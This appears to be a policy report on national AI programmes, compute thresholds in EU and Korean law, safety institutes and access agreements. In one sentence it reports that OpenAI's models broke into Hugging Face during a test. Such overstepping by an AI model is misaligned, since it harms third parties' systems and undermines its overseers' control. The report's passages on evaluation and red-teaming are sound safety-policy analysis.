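Suppose the teams can see each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. That would be worth about s − d to the runner-up, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

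s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/e.

The leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (d/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.3, it can choose full safety with the same lead.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each of n teams has a skill level drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the top team's average lead over the second is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 91 per cent with ten. The paper also finds that teams can make the race more dangerous by learning more about their own and each other's skill.

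A team that starts years behind does not reduce the leader's advantage. A Swiss or Indian programme adds nothing to d/e if OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer in capability to each other than to that programme. National programmes matter in this model only if they could plausibly win, or if they bring enough chips and engineers to another contender.

Access to the leader's technology could also affect enmity, meaning how much a government loses if another country wins the race. A government that expects to share in that technology loses less by coming second than one that expects another cut-off like that of June 2026. Reliable access for allies might therefore reduce the pressure to race, even among countries that keep their own programmes.

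The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and all safety work counted as delay. In practice, companies release many AI systems, customers may pay more for reliable ones, and some safety work makes a system more useful. The numbers above illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

### What defenders gain

Capable models can help defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. The next month, the US defence research agency DARPA finished a competition in which automated systems found and repaired flaws in real open-source software. Attackers also use AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and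 a British government department.

A domestic fallback makes a ministry less likely to lose AI services altogether. Suppose the ministry has a 10 per cent chance of losing access to its foreign AI service in a given year, and its domestic fallback has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing when needed. The ministry then has a 1 per cent chance of losing both that year. The chance would be higher if both services relied on the same cloud company or maintenance staff.

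The marginal argument also applies to defence. A ministry can download Kimi K3 as easily as an attacker can, so a weaker national model adds little as a fallback unless the ministry distrusts the Chinese weights or lacks the hardware for such a large model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the free GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks the defensive value of open models is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

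AISI regards the lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models as preparation time. During that period, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers get equally capable open models. A country can get this head start only through access to foreign closed models or a domestic model close to the frontier, not from a national model that trails the open frontier.

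The more reliable defensive gains come from people and computing centres. Engineers who have trained a model can better judge a foreign one, find what its safeguards miss and adapt it to local networks. AISI has built much of this skill by testing other organisations' models, so a government can acquire it without competing at the frontier. Domestic chips also allow a hospital or power company to use a downloaded model without sending its records abroad. A government would need the same staff and chips to carry out an attack.

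### Direction of risk by type of programme

A programme that attempts the frontier raises dual-use risk the most, because it could build a model more capable than the best open one and would have something worth stealing. The many programmes that only adapt open models could raise or lower the risk slightly. The ratings below depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, training models below the frontier would look more dangerous within a few years, but also more useful to defenders.

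| Type of programme | What could increase risk | What could reduce risk | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting open models, such as Chile's Latam-GPT | Damaged safeguards, or specialised training on dangerous data | Private local tools and better safety in local languages | About neutral, but up for specialised biology or hacking models |
| Training below the frontier, such as Switzerland's Apertus | A skilled team that could later do more dangerous work | A fallback, and staff who can test foreign models | About neutral now, possibly up later |
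| Hosting large clusters, such as Stargate UAE | Large-scale use of downloaded models for attack, military use and latent capacity | Enough chips to keep services and defences running after a cut-off | Up, by an amount that depends on who controls the chips |
| Attempting the frontier, as South Korea's larger project might if it grew | Release or theft of a uniquely capable model, accidents in testing and a closer race | A head start for the country's own defenders | Up, with the largest possible harm and the largest possible defensive gain |

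## Oversight of developers in many jurisdictions

If a national programme produced a dangerous model, that country's government would usually be best placed to stop it, because a foreign government would need help to inspect the developer or switch off its service. But the domestic regulator first has to know which models need attention. The European Union and South Korea, which both have laws on the most capable models, identify them mainly by training compute.

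### Compute thresholds in the EU and South Korea

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In October the Commission was reviewing answers to its questions about safety from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information does not imply a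 breach.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the criteria as more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers whose systems meet these criteria may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

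South Korea's penalties are small. A company is fined only if it ignores an order to correct a fault, and the maximum fine is 30 million won ($20,300) (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The chips that the government lends each team in its model competition are worth more than a thousand times that amount. The science ministry has also postponed most investigations and fines until at least January 2027, except after serious harm such as a death.

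| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 6% |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (United States) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| Grok 4 (United States) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000% | 500% |

The figures for A.X K1 and Apertus come from the usual rule of thumb, and those for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. The Llama figure is an estimate by Austria's telecoms regulator, reported in *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German Digital Magazin.

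Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is well above the Korean threshold, yet in January 2026 the Korean government believed that no model in the world met its criteria. Officials may have doubted the estimate, which Epoch calls speculative, or the two other criteria may have excluded the model. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so regulators have to rely on what developers report or on outside estimates.

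A developer whose general-purpose model is below the EU threshold but took at least about 10²³ FLOP to train still has to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. SK Telecom would have these duties if it offered A.X K1 in Europe, but it would not automatically have to test the model for hacking or biological misuse.

### What the thresholds miss

A fixed compute threshold is meant to represent a level of ability, but that level rises as training methods improve. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the ability they associated with that threshold would have needed only an eighth as much compute two years later, or about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom was training A.X K1 around that time and used more than this amount, though less than 10²⁵ FLOP.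 It may have trained less efficiently than the leading developers, but its model could plausibly do much of what worried legislators in 2023.

Critics of the EU threshold often have the opposite complaint. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that tens of models were about to pass it and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The two complaints are compatible because a single threshold can't both pick out the frontier, which requires raising it as the leaders spend more, and catch a fixed danger, which requires lowering it as methods improve.

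Neither approach measures a model's marginal risk. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls the Korean compute threshold blunt and favours oversight based on performance. The EU partly addresses the problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of 60 scientific experts. However, the panel has grounds for a warning only after someone has tested the model.

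Programmes that adapt foreign models are even less likely to come under the strictest rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Continued training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train Apertus. Such training could still remove safeguards or add knowledge of pathogens.

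Oversight also has a gap for specialised models, since the EU rules apply only to models that can do a wide range of tasks. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes Seoul's push for its own cybersecurity model to defend critical infrastructure. Such a model could be good at attacking networks while needing far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

South Korea's proposed Frontier AI project could eventually cross the country's own threshold. If each of its 10,000 new chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

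10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or just under four months. The first Korean developer subject to the strictest Korean rules might thus be one that the government had paid to reach the frontier.

### Exemptions and state sponsors

The Korean Act exempts AI developed or used solely for national defence or security. According to a legal summary from Taiwan's NYCU, the EU Act has a similar exemption. APC (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, lists the Korean exemption among the law's most controversial features.

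The exemption applies to models used solely for defence, so a general-purpose model stays under the law even if the army is one of its customers. But if the army copies the weights and trains them further for hacking, the copy serves only defence, and the civilian regulator loses authority over it. National programmes probably add more risk through military use than through crime, so the exemption removes civilian oversight where it would be most useful. Parliaments, courts and the armed forces' own lawyers can still impose limits, but they seldom have staff who can test a model.

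The EU's AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a similar accident in a European national programme might happen before the Act applied. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may nonetheless cover models that a company never releases publicly.

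Even where the law applies, the regulator may not want to use it. South Korea's science ministry chooses the teams in the national model competition, lends them chips and enforces the AI Basic Act. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used to run AI research at LG, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*. An LG team is one of the three still competing. The Act also directs public bodies to give AI products priority when they buy goods and services, The Asia Business Daily reports, so the state is a customer too. There is no evidence that Bae has favoured LG, but the ministry would be embarrassed if one of the three models it selected were found to be dangerous.

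Nuclear regulators had the same problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics doubted it could do both. Japan separated nuclear safety regulation from the ministry that promoted the industry only after the 2011 Fukushima accident. South Korea could likewise move enforcement of its AI law to a body that does not fund models.

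Supervision and support are more separate in the EU, where the Commission supervises Mistral and the French state is one of the company's supporters. But the Commission also pays for computers that European developers use and wants European AI to succeed.

### Safety policies outside the United States and China

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four joined later. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Three of them are based outside the United States and China: G42, South Korea's Naver and Canada's Cohere.

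The policies usually describe which abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. G42 has set thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, and may later add others for autonomous operation and manipulation. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 promises to add safeguards, change the model or limit its release. Naver promised to assess its most capable models every three months, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Cohere puts more weight on misuse and failures in business settings than on catastrophic abilities.

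G42 enforces its policy itself. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, names four members of the governance board, all company officers, including the general counsel. G42 also promises annual external reviews and a transparency report. These could reveal a breach of the policy, but the reviewers would have no power to stop a release, and the company's chairman is the national security adviser of the state most likely to object.

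As of December 2025, Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety policy, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for a similar document. Companies submit it to the Commission, so the public may see little of it.

None of the three teams left in South Korea's model competition is among the 20 signatories. Naver, which has a safety policy, is out of the competition. The government already scores the teams on technical independence and usability, so it could easily have required them to publish a safety policy to receive chips.

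Independent assessments of these policies are scarce and mostly unfavourable. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria, and no company scored more than 35 per cent. SaferAI is not entirely neutral about G42, which says SaferAI and METR supported the drafting of its policy. The grades also cover only the written policies, which companies may not follow.

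### What AI safety institutes can test

A regulator that does not want to rely on developers' tests can use an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates models. If the institute can access a model over a network, it can test it on simulated cyberattacks and expert biology questions, and try to get past its safeguards. To measure the model's full ability, the institute needs the developer to switch those safeguards off. To find out how much more dangerous further training could make the model, it needs the weights or a developer willing to do the training.

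The British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that institutes can evaluate a foreign model without any authority over its developer, but that this can leave them little time to act on the results. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the two institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot had scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July at the latest. If the institutes had found something alarming, they would have had at most four days after publication to persuade the Chinese company to change its plans.

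Tests also find dangerous abilities more easily than they rule them out. If a model fails an attack in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 26 per cent. An institute needs 299 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent. At the $46 per run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 299 runs would cost about $14,000, which even a small country can afford. Realistic test networks and people who can interpret the results are harder to get.

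South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for an AI safety research institute (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The existing institute belongs to a state research organisation under the science ministry, so the ministry sponsors both the institute and the teams it might test. Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand a model and works by agreement with developers.

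Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At the start of 2026, it focused on common methods for measuring and evaluating AI rather than on approving or blocking models. In an earlier joint exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Korean, Farsi and Kiswahili, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English.

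This is useful for national programmes, which often serve languages that American developers test poorly. A country without an institute could also ask a member to evaluate its model. But neither the UAE nor Switzerland was among the founders, and the network cannot require anyone to submit a model. If an institute found a serious danger in another member's state-funded model, it could only inform that government, which might not act.

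### American operators of foreign data centres

The United States has some legal power over computing abroad through the companies that run it. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects, worth a total of $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. They tried to identify each project's operator, the company that runs the facility or provides cloud services from it.

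| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because they run the large ones. Their true share of the value could be much higher, because some projects have no identified operator. American companies hold about 75 per cent of the value among projects with a known operator, and would hold 84 per cent of the total value if they also ran all the projects without one.

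The study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, and it counts planned centres that companies may never build. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and most of the other recent national projects. It is good evidence that a country's data centres often have foreign operators, but weaker evidence of what share do today.

Under international law, a state can regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. The United States could therefore require American operators to identify large customers, record how much computing each one uses, report very large training runs or cut off a particular customer. An operator would notice a training run like A.X K1's, which used more than 1,000 chips for 73 days, even if it could not see what the model was learning.

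Unlike a refusal to export, such a requirement reaches chips that are already installed. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Together, these would give Washington some legal authority over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76,

or about 76 per cent of the total.

Legal authority over a facility abroad does not guarantee control of it, because the host country also has jurisdiction and its police are much closer. The host could forbid a local subsidiary to obey foreign orders, as the EU has done since 1996 with certain American sanctions. It could also reserve sensitive work for operators outside American jurisdiction. France similarly has a security certificate that requires cloud providers to be protected from non-European law. In response, Microsoft and Google have supplied technology to French-controlled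 companies that run the service.

Richardson and colleagues accept that the United States would probably have to negotiate with host states, as it has over the 2018 law on data that American companies store abroad. They also found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so this leverage may not be available to either government there.

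A host government is more likely to cooperate if the rules address dangers it also cares about. It would probably accept an American operator cutting off a ransomware gang, but would resist one that reported on its defence ministry's computing. After one such report, it might insist on local operators for everything. The conditions on Gulf chip deals avoid part of this problem because the host government agrees to them in advance.

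### Access in return for safety commitments

A wider agreement could offer a country dependable access to American frontier models if its government accepted duties for its own programme. The government might have to secure its models' weights, report incidents, let outside institutes test models before release, and not publish any model above an agreed level of dangerous ability. The United States would promise not to cut off access without notice and a stated reason.

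Stanford FSI describes this kind of "assured access" bargain in its account of a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June 2026. The participants, who came from universities, industry and civil society, thought that many countries could meet most of their needs with cheaper models but would still want frontier models for a few purposes. That would give Washington something to offer even to governments that mostly use open-weight models.

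Distrust of the United States is the most serious obstacle. Suppose access is worth V to a country, its safety duties cost C, and a sudden cut-off would do damage D because ministries and companies had come to rely on the service. If p is the chance of a cut-off, the country gains from the agreement when

(1 − p)V − pD > C.

If V is 100, C is 30 and D is 0, the country accepts any risk of a cut-off below 70 per cent. If D rises to 200, it accepts only a risk below 23 per cent. A country that plans to build more on American models therefore needs the promise to be more reliable.

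The workshop took place five days after the order against Anthropic, while the company's two newest models were still offline, so distrust may have been unusually high. But it persisted after access returned. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that in late August Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of South Korea's main AI policy council, warned that controls on frontier models could return at any time and gave this as a reason to keep building Korean models.

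A notice period would help by lowering D, since users would have time to move to something else. The United States could also let an American company keep a copy of the weights in the partner's country and run it there during the notice period. This would make the promise more credible but create another site from which someone could steal the weights. A promise that Congress had approved would be harder for a later administration to abandon than a letter from the Commerce Department.

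Bargaining power is another problem. Stanford FSI gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples of assets the United States wants, but it is unclear what countries without such assets could offer. Threatening to withhold an asset may also work only once, because suppliers then look for alternatives.

The safety duties are easiest to accept where they do the least good. Chile's Latam-GPT adapts an open model, so Chile would give up almost nothing by promising not to publish anything more dangerous than what is already available. South Korea would give up more if it ever trained a model with unique hacking abilities, and it might then prefer to keep the model and do without the agreement.

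### Different views of what is dangerous

The workshop also found that catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and out-of-control AI agents, had not been central to debates about AI sovereignty. Many governments see these risks as remote and worry more about dependence on a few foreign companies, loss of local data and, in poorer countries, jobs in the informal economy. Most foreign reactions to the Fable 5 shutdown were about American control over access, even though the order was supposed to be about a dangerous capability.

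This summarises what experts said at one event, and a survey of governments might show more variation. South Korea is a partial exception. It wrote safety duties for frontier models into law and takes AI hacking seriously, but it has also concluded that it needs a strong cyber model of its own, which adds another developer. Greater concern about a risk therefore does not always make a government more willing to accept outside limits.

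An agreement could start with problems that both sides recognise. A ministry that cares little about engineered viruses may still want help protecting its power grid, or tests that show whether a model gives bad medical advice in the national language. The staff and procedures for those tests would also help test for more dangerous abilities later. If American negotiators began with catastrophic risk, they might seem to be looking for a reason to keep the technology to themselves.

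### Pooled programmes

If several countries built one model together, there would be fewer developers to supervise. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of publishing something dangerous, reducing their number from ten to two would lower the chance of at least one dangerous release from 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. A pooled programme is also more likely to be large enough for the law to cover it. Six programmes the size of A.X K1 could each stay below the EU threshold, but one model trained with their combined computing would exceed it.

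The comparison is too favourable to pooling if pooling also produces better models. A group with six times the money could get closer to the frontier, where the release or theft of a model would do more harm. Pooling improves safety most if the group's members also share the cost of security and testing, which few of them could afford alone.

European countries have so far cooperated more on buying computers than on developing models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that state-backed AI clusters in Europe and Central Asia increased from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because of joint schemes such as EuroHPC, in which the EU and national governments jointly buy supercomputers. These machines are in many countries and serve many research groups and companies, so joint funding has increased the number of places where someone could train a model, although public supercomputers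 have known operators and application procedures.

Chatham House recommends some form of pooling, as do Woodward and Rogoyski, but governments would have to agree on where to put the computers, whose languages come first and who may use the model for military purposes. Each government also has a reason to let the others pay while it keeps a national champion. Stanford FSI adds that Washington might see an independent group as a security problem and try to break it up by offering its members separate deals. A country like South Korea could probably get good terms in such a deal, and its departure would leave the others with less money and fewer engineers.

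Uranium enrichment offers a precedent for joint control of a dual-use technology. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together, through what became the company Urenco. A committee of the three governments supervises the work and must approve any transfer of the technology to another country. A similar committee could decide on releases and transfers of AI weights, so that no government could publish a model or give it to its army without the others' agreement.

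The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, but it did not prevent theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them for its nuclear weapons programme. The governments had agreed on who could receive the technology, but each relied on the others and their contractors to keep it secure.
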